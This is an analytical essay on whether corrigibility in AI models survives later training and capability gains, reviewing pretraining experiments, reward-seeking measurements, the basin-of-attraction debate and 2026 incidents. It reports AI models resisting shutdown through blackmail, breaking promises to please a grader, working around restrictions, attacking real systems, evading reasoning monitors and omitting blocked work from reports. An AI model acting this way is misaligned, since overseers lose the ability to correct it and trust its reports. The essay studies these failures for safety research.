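Later training for harmless purposes is the more difficult problem for corrigibility, because overseers will keep updating the systems they use. A company might train its agent to handle a new accounting system and accidentally make it less willing to stop when told. The studies that found refusals to be fragile don't show that this happens, since they measured whether models helped with harmful requests, not whether they obeyed their overseers. But there is no obvious reason why corrigibility added late in training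 should survive further training better than refusals added late.

Sam and colleagues tested whether the effects of safety training last longer if it starts during pretraining. They trained small models (1.7 billion parameters) on 600 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. The safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. One model received this data from the start. Two others trained only on safe text at first and began receiving the safety data later, one after 20 percent of pretraining and the other after 60 percent. A fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

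With ordinary text generation, it was generally hardest to get harmful answers from the models that started at 20 or 60 percent. After further training on school maths problems, starting at around 20 percent worked best. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise what it should refuse.

Starting at the beginning was better for one purpose, discarding dangerous drafts. Some versions of the data tagged harmful text, and a search procedure used the model's predictions of that tag to decide which drafts to discard. This worked best when the model had seen the tag from the start.

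Sam and colleagues suspect that a model absorbs a safety lesson more deeply if it already understands language, and learns only a shallow rule if the lesson comes too early. They didn't test this explanation, though it would fit Harms's reason for pretraining first. A later start also meant less safety data, but that can't explain the whole pattern, since the models that started in the middle often did best.

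The safety data did not noticeably harm ability. The model trained on it from the start averaged 37.2 percent on standard tests, and the model that first received it 60 percent of the way through training averaged 35.6 percent. However, none of these models solved more than 8 percent of the maths problems. They can show how refusals persist, but they are poor stand-ins for an agent that could understand a plan to retrain it.

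### Changing what a model reads about AI

Web text contains many stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown. A model that has been trained on them and is then told "You are an AI assistant" might use them as a guide to its own behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on.

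Each of the four models was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One was trained on ordinary text. Another was trained on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and lecture transcripts about AIs facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AIs chose badly in the documents for one of these models and chose well in the documents for the other, usually after considering the bad option.

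The test had 4,174 imagined situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. Others involve avoiding shutdown, gathering power, deception and flattery. The reported rates therefore measure good behaviour broadly, and corrigibility is one part of that.

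The invented documents described situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The rest had no matching documents, so they show whether the lesson carried over. Before post-training, the models chose the bad action at these rates:

| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Little about AI | 31% | 22% |
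| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model picking at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the first model was close to guessing. Although filtering out the discussion of AI helped, the figures are weak evidence that web text gives models a preference for escaping control. They are much better evidence that a small amount of text can give a model a consistent preference for the good option, even in situations the documents didn't cover.

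Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same behaviour training, on about 2 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This did not close the gap in their behaviour. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs.

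Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, which would fit the poor result that Sam and colleagues got from safe text alone. Post-training made the model trained on good examples slightly worse. Its post-training data dealt mostly with misuse, such as toxic requests, and contained little about deception or power. So later training can weaken a disposition by concentrating on something else.

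To test whether the documents had to come early, the experimenters trained other versions of the model that received them only in midtraining or in a short extra stage at the very end, with about a tenth as many tokens of invented text. Before post-training, the late documents changed behaviour more than documents spread through the whole of pretraining. In a comparison after post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout made bad choices 13.2 percent of the time, against 15.2 percent for the model trained on them only at the end.

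A developer who finds a mistake in the documents could therefore correct it without repeating all of pretraining. Each of these small models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip to train, and a frontier model takes far more. Being able to correct mistakes this way matters for corrigibility because, as Harms and Wentworth agree, people will probably make mistakes in describing it.

The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49 percent to 45 percent when training included the documents throughout, and to 47 percent when it included them only at the end. Some individual scores fell further. On questions about everyday physical situations, the score fell from 66 percent to 55 percent with the documents throughout, and to 63 percent with them only at the end. Christiano would want to know whether these drops shrink as models grow. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only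 one training run of each version, so they couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

Model size could also affect the main result. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that larger models more strongly retain what they learned in pretraining, which is encouraging if developers choose the pretraining text well. But their own models were too weak to work as agents, so the test recorded only which action a model selected in writing. The study also left out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a frontier model gets much of its practice at acting.

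OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addresses that gap, since OpenAI's agents also learn from text about AIs escaping human control. In follow-up experiments with reinforcement learning, the documents helped in chat, especially early in the reinforcement learning, but brought no broad improvement on tests of scheming by agents. In most settings, documents about badly behaved AIs helped as much as documents about well-behaved ones. The models may have benefited mainly from having the relevant concepts available, rather than a good example to copy.

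### Explaining the rules before giving examples

Another experiment, closer to corrigibility, tested the order that Anthropic has tried, in which a model trains on documents about its rules before it trains on examples of following them. A team led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program placed these documents between pretraining and behaviour training, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

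The team first showed that the order might matter because what a model has already read can affect what it learns from later examples. They trained two models on identical examples of preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie. One model had previously read documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a concern for affordability. After training on the examples, the first model leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

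In the main test, an agent learned that someone was about to shut it down, and it had opportunities for blackmail, spying or leaking data. Reading the explanations first reduced the rate of such behaviour from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B and from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B. Deliberative Alignment, an OpenAI method, reduced the rates less, to 14 and 48 percent. With the explanations, the team also needed 10 to 60 times fewer behaviour examples to reach comparable results.

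The reasons in the documents mattered as well as the rules. Models given only rules sometimes twisted them, for example by arguing that their own deletion was an irreversible action of the kind a rule prohibited. Nayebi's ranking would settle this conflict, because it puts access to the off-switch above keeping options open, but a language model has to infer such a ranking from the text it is given. Models given the explanations more often recognised their own bias towards self-preservation and respected human oversight.

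This is a real test of one part of corrigibility, on models large enough to act as agents. It doesn't show whether the models would help an overseer find their faults or accept a change to their goals. Li's team also didn't test whether the effect lasts through reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning does to earlier lessons

Reinforcement learning starts from whatever the model already does. In work on mathematics and coding, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025, *Echo Chamber*) found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours from pretraining. Geodesic's toy model illustrates a similar "rich-get-richer" effect. If two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, the model tries its usual way more often, so that way is reinforced more. A model that usually asks permission could therefore learn to ask even more often, as long as asking doesn't lower its reward.

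The outlook is worse if asking does cost something. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses such cases with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how a trait spreads under selection. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's average level = Cov(trait, success) / average success

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts that show the trait succeed more often and negative if they succeed less often.

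Suppose an agent stops to ask permission in half of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 40 percent of the time, because the grader counts unfinished work as failure, and the others succeed 60 percent of the time. The covariance between asking and success is −0.05. Dividing it by the average success of 0.5 gives a change of −0.1, so the share of attempts in which the agent asks falls from 50 to 40 percent. If training keeps selecting in the same way, the share falls to 31 percent in the next round and 23 percent in the one after, so the agent is learning to stop asking even though nobody set out to teach it that.

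Earlier training can delay this decline. If good pretraining raised the starting share from 50 to 99 percent, the agent would still ask in about 63 percent of attempts after ten rounds, compared with less than 2 percent if it had started at 50. But after twenty rounds the share would be down to 3 percent. In this simple model, only a change in what the grader rewards can reverse the decline.

Real reinforcement learning doesn't copy successful attempts in such exact proportions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* first tests the equation in a very small artificial system where everything can be calculated exactly. It keeps the reward the same and varies how common a trait is and how closely the trait goes with success. The equation matched the changes in the trait very closely. The paper then applies the equation to small language models. It studies traits in general, so the permission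 example shows how corrigibility could decline, not that anyone has measured this happening.

### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning could also preserve good behaviour while changing the reason for it. A model might start out keeping its promises because it values honesty, and end up keeping them because it expects a grader to check. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second disposition reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model with either motive behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

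The researchers, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, solved this by changing what a model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote thousands of false documents, including news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. In another, these preferences were the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described what people and graders preferred, but never how AI models responded.
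3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the results.

If the first copy used double quotation marks in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap in favour of the grader would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership would show a negative gap. Early trials that changed only the belief about the grader had not worked, because a model could conclude that everyone else wanted the same thing as the grader.

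Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capability-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps in comparisons that didn't involve the grader changed much less.

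They then turned from punctuation to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The new documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
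|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a developer who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that reinforcement learning had improved it. In one recorded case, the late version recalled that the leadership treated broken promises as failures, worked out that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and broke its promise.

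A model could learn to accept shutdown for the same reason. Overseers would see it stop every time during training, but they might lose control of it in an unusual situation where it expected no reward for stopping. Further training might only teach it more about what graders reward. The experiment measured reward-seeking and honesty, not corrigibility, but it shows why a finished model's behaviour can be a poor guide to whether it has kept what it learned earlier.

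To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, though it did poorly on the user-pleasing model in three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

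The growth during o3's training was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. Because these versions had no safety training, their rates don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment at least avoids the problem of small models, since o3 was a frontier system.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. It may have had too little reinforcement learning, or the wrong kind, but one failed replication isn't enough to tell which.

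One possible explanation is the variety of the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

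If an AI trains for 1,000 rounds on a single kind of problem, a trick that works only on that problem is reinforced 1,000 times. If developers spread the same rounds over 100 kinds of problem, each such trick is reinforced only 10 times, but "work out what the grader wants" can still be reinforced in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

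This prediction is about traits that spread, and van der Weij and colleagues did not set out to measure corrigibility. It is still uncomfortable for developers, because varied training is also a standard way to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. By the same reasoning, corrigibility could benefit from variety if graders in many environments rewarded it, but if they ignored it, variety would mostly help competing traits.

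### Good behaviour that depends on where the model is

Anthropic ran a harsher test of whether a model keeps what it learned earlier in training. As Astral Codex Ten describes, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. The resulting "Hacker Opus" cheated freely on graded tasks, but outside them it behaved no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to.

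The model did these things only when Qi and colleagues told it that they would grade the result and made a grader clearly visible. The earlier training had survived, but only in some situations. The refusal to escape bears directly on corrigibility, while most of the other tests measured good conduct more generally. Since this was a version of a frontier model, the result suggests that greater size alone doesn't protect early training from a bad grader.

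Findings from other experiments differ on how far such damage spreads. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat at coding also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. Attempts to reproduce this in open models have had mixed results. In Anthropic's experiment, either varied safety training or preventing the cheating remedied the problem. Both apply late in training, so even a developer who starts working on corrigibility early has to continue through the late stages.

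### Teaching corrigibility during reinforcement learning

Developers can also train for corrigibility in the last stage itself. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations designed to reward good traits, including corrigibility, truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, these conversations made up only a small share of the reinforcement learning data, but the model improved on 44 of 53 tests of behaviour such as deception, flattery and cheating. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health. This is encouraging evidence that developers don't need to finish making a model corrigible before reinforcement learning begins. But the score combines many kinds of good behaviour, so a model could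 improve on most of the tests without becoming more willing to accept correction.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the traits lasted. Hostile prompts had much less effect on the trained model, and later training on harmful examples eroded its good behaviour less. It remained just as easy to steer with helpful instructions. A developer would want these results for most virtues.

Corrigibility is a special case because it includes letting overseers change the model. If a trait survives harmful training because the model is generally hard to alter, that same resistance could make it harder for overseers to correct the trait if they discover they taught it badly. A corrigible model should resist a stranger's attempt to retrain it but yield to its overseers. To tell the two apart, it needs a designated channel like the one in Hudson's definition, and the test with harmful examples didn't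 cover this.

Researchers have seen capable models preserve earlier dispositions through later training that was meant to change them. Tice and colleagues therefore suggest that good pretraining might stop a model from acquiring an unwanted goal early in post-training and then protecting it, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, it matters more to teach corrigibility early than most other traits, such as politeness, because a model that learns late to accept correction may already have a goal it would rather keep.

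## Does corrigibility survive as a system becomes more capable?

Teaching a model early to accept correction helps only if the disposition lasts. Even a 1 percent chance of losing corrigibility in each round of training adds up over many rounds. Christiano argues that a nearly corrigible AI will help its overseers repair it, so its errors should shrink over time. He calls the range of dispositions for which this is true a basin of attraction.

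### The basin of attraction

An agent that builds other agents normally prefers them to share its own goals. If it has learned a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it will pass the distortion on, and later agents may add distortions of their own. In his 2017 essay, Christiano argues that a corrigible agent would behave differently. His argument has four premises:

1. The agent wants its successors to share the overseer's actual preferences, even where its own picture of them is wrong.
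2. However rough that picture is, the agent knows that she would like it to become more accurate.
3. The agent therefore helps her find its errors, and it builds successors that have fewer of them.
4. No single change, from training or from added ability, is big enough to stop the agent from doing this.

Suppose an assistant wrongly believes that its owner likes early meetings. If it were committed to its own beliefs, it would build a successor that also books early meetings, whereas a corrigible assistant would first check with its owner and pass the corrected preference on to the successor.

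The first premise rules out an agent that accepts correction only as a means to an end. Christiano describes an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and lets her correct it because correction serves those values. If its values differ slightly from hers, it may serve its own better by preventing the correction, and the two become adversaries.

Christiano compares the usual view of AI safety to walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall. He thinks a series of corrigible agents would be more like walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes guide a walker back to the path. He admits that this is a simplification, because some small changes to a mind would still be disastrous, and developers have to design agents for which such changes are unlikely. He also grants that an agent might lose its learned corrigibility in situations unlike its training, and that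 corrigibility itself doesn't protect against this.

A made-up example shows why the fourth premise matters. An agent starts with an error score of 0 and stops helping with its own repair once the score passes 30. Each upgrade adds 5 points, so without repairs the seventh upgrade takes the score to 35. If the agent and its developers halve the score before each upgrade, it stays below 10 however many upgrades follow. But if one upgrade added 26 points, a score of about 10 would be halved to about 5 and then rise to about 31, and the developers could no longer count on the agent's help.

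Harms reaches a similar conclusion in *0. CAST* (2024), the summary of his proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He thinks corrigibility is nearly the only useful goal that an agent has no reason to protect from change, so an almost corrigible AI should help its makers improve it.

In November 2025, Harms debated the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen and gave an example of how failing to make an AI fully corrigible could still turn out well. Suppose developers try to build an AI that only wants to be off, but they get one that wants never to be switched on again. That AI has a reason to disable anyone who might restart it. If they aim for corrigibility instead, they might get an AI that would seize power after reading a certain kind of prompt. Until it reads one, it still wants its overseers to stay in control, so it may discover the weakness and warn them.

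Harms also wrote that almost corrigible AIs might instead become less corrigible as they learn, because corrigibility may be "anti-natural". In 2024 he said he didn't know which effect would be stronger.

### Is deference an unnatural way to think?

Yudkowsky raised this objection in his 2018 exchange with Christiano. He accepted that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than human values as a whole. But he expected it to be very hard to produce by training, because almost any detailed way of thinking leads an intelligent agent away from deference.

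Yudkowsky compared a deferential superintelligence to one that believes 51 is prime, although 51 is 3 × 17. He thinks a mind could exist that was brilliant at everything else but kept this belief even when it put the mind at a disadvantage, and never learned to work around it. But its makers would have to keep the AI from discovering the truth in any way. When it packed 51 boxes into three rows of 17, it would have to miss the obvious conclusion, and such cases would become more frequent as it learned more mathematics. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could create such a stable false belief by training the AI on examples in which people pretended that 51 was prime.

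He also imagined that baby-eating aliens had trained a person to defer to them. The deference might last while the person had ordinary intelligence, but would be much less likely to if the person became vastly more intelligent, understood the aliens exactly and could rewrite their own mind. Respect for the aliens wouldn't be enough to preserve it, because the person's other ways of thinking would still lead away from deference.

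The comparison between corrigibility and a belief that 51 is prime is weaker than it might seem. An AI with that belief is mistaken and will keep finding evidence against it in arithmetic. Wanting an overseer to stay in control isn't a factual error, so the pressure against deference has to come from something else, most obviously another goal. This is why Harms wants corrigibility to be the AI's only goal.

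Doubt can also be an unstable reason for deference. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) considers an agent that defers because it knows its own reasoning may be flawed. As it learns, it has to become confident about many things, but to remain corrigible it must never become fully confident in certain parts of its own thinking. Gillen believes this is possible in principle but would be an impressive achievement in a realistic AI. Harms's agent doesn't depend on doubt, because it wants the overseer in charge even when it is sure of itself.

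Christiano thought that developers might not have to solve alignment again at each level of capability. He compared it to a cryptography program that, once it works, can protect messages against faster computers by using longer keys. He put the chance that alignment is like this at more than one in three, and he thought Yudkowsky was more than 90 percent confident that it isn't.

Experiments on current models can't settle whether corrigibility survives as systems become more capable, because Yudkowsky's prediction is about minds that understand their overseers completely and can redesign themselves. If he is right, good behaviour in weaker models is weak evidence about how those minds would behave.

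### Gillen's cargo ship

Gillen's main argument would apply even if deference were perfectly natural. He thinks developers will fix the faults they can see and then have nothing left to work on, while more serious faults remain.

He asks us to imagine building a new kind of cargo ship. The builder can test it on a lake as often as necessary, but must promise the customer that it will survive a storm in mid-ocean after ten years of wear. The first versions leak, drag in the water or handle badly with certain loads. These faults are easy to see on the lake, so the builder soon has a ship that passes every test.

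Most of the work remains. No lake test can strain the hull as much as an ocean storm, so the builder has to estimate the largest waves, calculate how strong each part must be and test the parts separately. The builder also has to predict the effects of salt, sea life, minor collisions and careless crews. A careful builder can do all this, but the ship will sink if its builder fixes only the problems that appear on the lake.

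For an AI, the lake is the period when it has little power and hasn't thought much about itself. Gillen's equivalent of the storm comes after the AI has helped run ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself with its engineers' approval, noticed its own bad habits, and thought hard about why it does what it does. He thinks engineers know too little about how training shapes an AI to predict the effects of this distribution shift.

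One of his examples is an agent that consults an imagined overseer only when it thinks she knows more than it does. Early on, she knows more about nearly everything, so it constantly considers what she would want. Once it knows more than she does in every field, it stops. Its rule hasn't changed, and early tests would have revealed no problem. Other agents might have a desire they never consider until they can satisfy it, or might drop a good habit once they examine the reasons for it.

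The easiest way to fix bad behaviour is to train the model against examples of it, but this can make matters worse. Once the behaviour disappears, developers may not know whether they removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test. If the cause remains, they have also lost their evidence of it.

The earlier calculation can include hidden faults. Suppose tests reveal only half of the new error from each upgrade. Developers keep halving the visible part, but the hidden part builds up:

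| Number of upgrades | Visible error | Hidden error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| 11 | 5.0 | 27.5 | 32.5 |

The developers see the error level off at about 5, so they have good reason to think the process is working. At the eleventh upgrade, the agent passes 30 and stops helping them.

Whether corrigibility survives depends on how many faults testing misses, which nobody has measured. Gillen estimates this by taking several theories of how an AI might work and imagining all the faults under each that could pass every available test and cause trouble later. He concludes that the approach is almost certain to fail, but acknowledges that imagining faults this way may produce many that are extremely unlikely. His argument gives good reason to distrust a clean test record, but much weaker support for the claim that failure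 is almost certain.

### Can developers keep finding faults?

One reply is that fixing each fault developers find must improve the odds at least a little. Gillen agrees, but he expects the gains to run out quickly once the obvious faults are gone. Developers then have to decide whether to go ahead with what they have or wait until someone can engineer corrigibility that withstands later changes.

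Developers could also avoid any sudden change in conditions through gradual adversarial training, in which they keep finding failures and training the AI on them as it slowly takes on more research and freedom. Christiano suggested something similar in 2018. Yudkowsky was worried about strange inputs that a system would meet only after training, and Christiano replied that developers would train it on the inputs it was generating, however strange they became. He thought occasional mistakes would be tolerable as long as none was irreversible. He recognised that the hard case was a model whose rare mistake was to dismantle the mechanism for correcting it.

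Gillen doesn't think going slowly solves the problem. By the time the problem matters, the AI is a better researcher than most people. If it discovers that it would rather not be corrigible, it can probably recognise tests and behave well during them. Training on each failure could still hide the cause. Going slowly is like sailing the cargo ship a little further out each day, which helps only if the ship shows signs of strain before it breaks.

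A nearly corrigible AI might point out those signs itself, which is the core of the basin argument. Gillen replies that the AI is in much the same position as its developers, because it hasn't been through the change either and can only guess what it will want afterwards. A reader of his essay suggested that the AI could begin to notice a problem while it still wants to help, and report it then. Gillen accepted that this could happen. The agent with the imagined overseer, for instance, might notice that it consults her less and less. But he expects most such changes to be abrupt, because a mind that examines one of its habits usually decides quickly whether to endorse it.

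The reader answered that people often lose their religion in stages, as their suspicions grow, and that even after rejecting a habit they may take years to change it. Gillen thought religion was a decent analogy, with the developers as a pastor who tries to catch each doubt in time, and he agreed that this sometimes works. If so, the outcome depends on how quickly a mind changes once it starts to examine itself, and neither of them had evidence of how quickly an AI would change.

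Gillen also doubts that reading an AI's written reasoning would catch problems early. A desire the AI has never considered won't appear there. Models can also plan ahead within a single step, before they write anything down, so a capable one might foresee the consequences of recording a thought and leave it out.

### Where Harms and Gillen disagree

Neither of the two wants anyone to build a superintelligence soon. Both would rather aim for corrigibility than for good values, because a corrigible AI lets people correct mistakes. They disagree about whether repeated testing and repair can make an AI corrigible.

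Harms thinks the simplicity of corrigibility improves the odds. He has listed more than thirty things that people want from a corrigible agent, such as honesty and not acting too fast for its overseers to follow. He would prefer the agent to learn the single idea behind the list, because training for each item separately would leave gaps, and nobody would know how the agent would settle conflicts between items. In the debate, he used the ship example to argue that a builder who understands seaworthiness has a chance of getting even the first ship right, while one who works from a list of parts may forget that ships can capsize.

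Gillen replied that the outcome depends on which solution is simplest for the training process. People may see one idea behind thirty examples, while training produces something else that fits all thirty. Harms granted that he couldn't be sure, but argued that developers have to aim at something, and he thinks corrigibility is at least much simpler than human values.

Harms conceded more on the basin itself. The image of a ball rolling downhill suggests that each repair moves an agent a small distance in the right direction. Gillen had convinced him that current methods don't guarantee this, since a little more training can change behaviour a great deal. This leaves the fourth premise of Christiano's argument without support. Harms still thinks a nearly corrigible AI would be more likely than other AIs to help repair itself, but he said that persuading every company to adopt his target would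 not by itself change his estimate of the risk.

A reviewer of *0. CAST* is more hopeful, and thinks the basin is still an important advantage, though a weaker and less reliable one than the metaphor suggests. The reviewer takes Gillen's complaint to count against current ways of training and checking AI, not against corrigibility as a goal. Gillen could accept much of this. He can imagine things going well if engineers, or the AIs working with them, realise that they can't find and fix faults well enough, and pause to develop AI whose beliefs and desires people can read directly.

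### Evidence from the models of 2026

Several reports from 2026 bear on this dispute, although none followed one system as it became more capable. Newer models differ from older ones in their training as well as their ability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capability.

In September, Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skill. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

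Nobody ordered these models to stop, so the incidents don't show whether they would have accepted correction. The incidents are more relevant to corrigibility in the broad sense, because an agent that cared about its overseers' control would have raised its doubts before doing something drastic. One model did stop when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the case from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so the original stop may have been luck.

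Two of the findings fit Gillen's argument. Anthropic had seen no sign of misconduct this serious in its checks before release. Its new monitors for reading models' written reasoning would also have missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 argued convincingly in its reasoning that nothing was real.

The next models are better evidence for repeated repair. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found less biased reasoning in its newest models on a test it had kept out of training, so the improvement probably isn't confined to the cases it trained on. But before each harmful action, the newer models stated that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. So we can't infer from these results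 what the models would do if they believed the target was real.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had the same difficulty with a separate incident. In its July test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The internet access was deliberate in this case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute reported no harm. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it found that the model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real, unconnected person. Asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so recognising the harm was evidently not enough to stop it.

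Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's tests, and they more often said that they were being tested. They may have become less willing to attack, better at recognising when to behave well, or both. The basin argument depends on the first explanation. Gillen expects the second, although a model that mentions its suspicion is at least not hiding it.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. This is closer to a failure of corrigibility, because restrictions are one way overseers control a system. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, so the problem isn't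 limited to the most capable systems. Incidents like these can't show whether the problem becomes more common as models improve, because more capable models also get harder tasks and more chances to misbehave.

OpenAI's results from November were mixed. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is a small failure of corrigibility in the broad sense, since overseers can't correct a problem they don't know about. Extra instructions greatly reduced the omissions in OpenAI's coding agent, so a poor reporting habit may explain them better than a wish to hide things.

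The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's safety report on the model, is less reassuring. The model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Being able to evade a monitor doesn't mean that a model will try to. But gradual adversarial training depends on developers seeing faults as they appear, and these results suggest that faults are getting harder to see.

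In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) sums up the review as agreeing that the risk is low but doubting the methods behind the claim. METR's best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

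People can correct a weak system whether or not it is corrigible, so the low risk so far is poor evidence that Anthropic's models would remain under control if they were more capable. METR's judgment doesn't mean that the models are incorrigible, but the protection their limited abilities provide may not last long. METR also estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

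## How does the answer change with the speed of capability gains?

Faster progress can leave people too little time to correct an AI, even when each new model is only a little better than the last. Christiano answered the charge that his plan was circular by relying on small steps in capability, so that an aligned AI almost as capable as the one in training could help oversee it. But small steps don't guarantee enough calendar time to notice a fault, work out what caused it, change the training and test the result.

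### Small steps in quick succession

Suppose AI takes 100 equal steps to get from human-level research ability to something far beyond it. If this takes ten years, a new step comes about every five weeks. If it takes one year, a step comes every three or four days. Each system is just as close in capability to its predecessor in both cases, so the predecessor is equally well placed to help oversee it.

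Faster capability gains make it much harder for people to repair faults. If a repair takes them three months, AI advances two or three steps in that time in the slow case and 25 in the fast one, where the fix must then work on a system 25 steps beyond the one they studied. They could hand more of the repair to the AIs, which is the point of iterated amplification, but then nobody outside the series would be checking whether the AIs are still corrigible. The plan therefore depends more on corrigibility surviving each step without human help when capability grows faster.

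There can also be plenty of time but no continuity, which is the case Byrnes worries about. In early 2026 he discussed it with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, who had been using Anthropic's coding agent. Liron was struck that such a capable agent did its work, stopped and waited for the next instruction. This made him slightly more hopeful, because he had expected even simple tasks to push an agent like that towards extreme behaviour.

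Byrnes was less impressed, because he expects a different kind of AI to overtake language models. He thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, while the next kind will get it from reinforcement learning and planning, as he believes human brains do. Such a system could have a very different disposition, so developers might spend years correcting language models and learn little about the AI that overtakes them.

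Part of his case is weaker now. He thought language models struggle with problems far from their training data, but AI has since produced a great deal of new mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano thinks the advances of October alone surpassed those of the previous decade. But a new kind of AI could still appear, and AI systems that do research might find it sooner than people would.

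### Counting correction cycles

A simple model helps to show what speed does. Its numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. A correction cycle is one round of finding a fault, understanding it, changing the training and testing again. The window for correction opens with the first system that shows the relevant faults. It closes with the first system whose faults nobody can undo, for instance because it can prevent people from retraining it. Then

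number of cycles = length of the window / length of one cycle

With a window of 36 months and cycles of three months, developers get 12 attempts.

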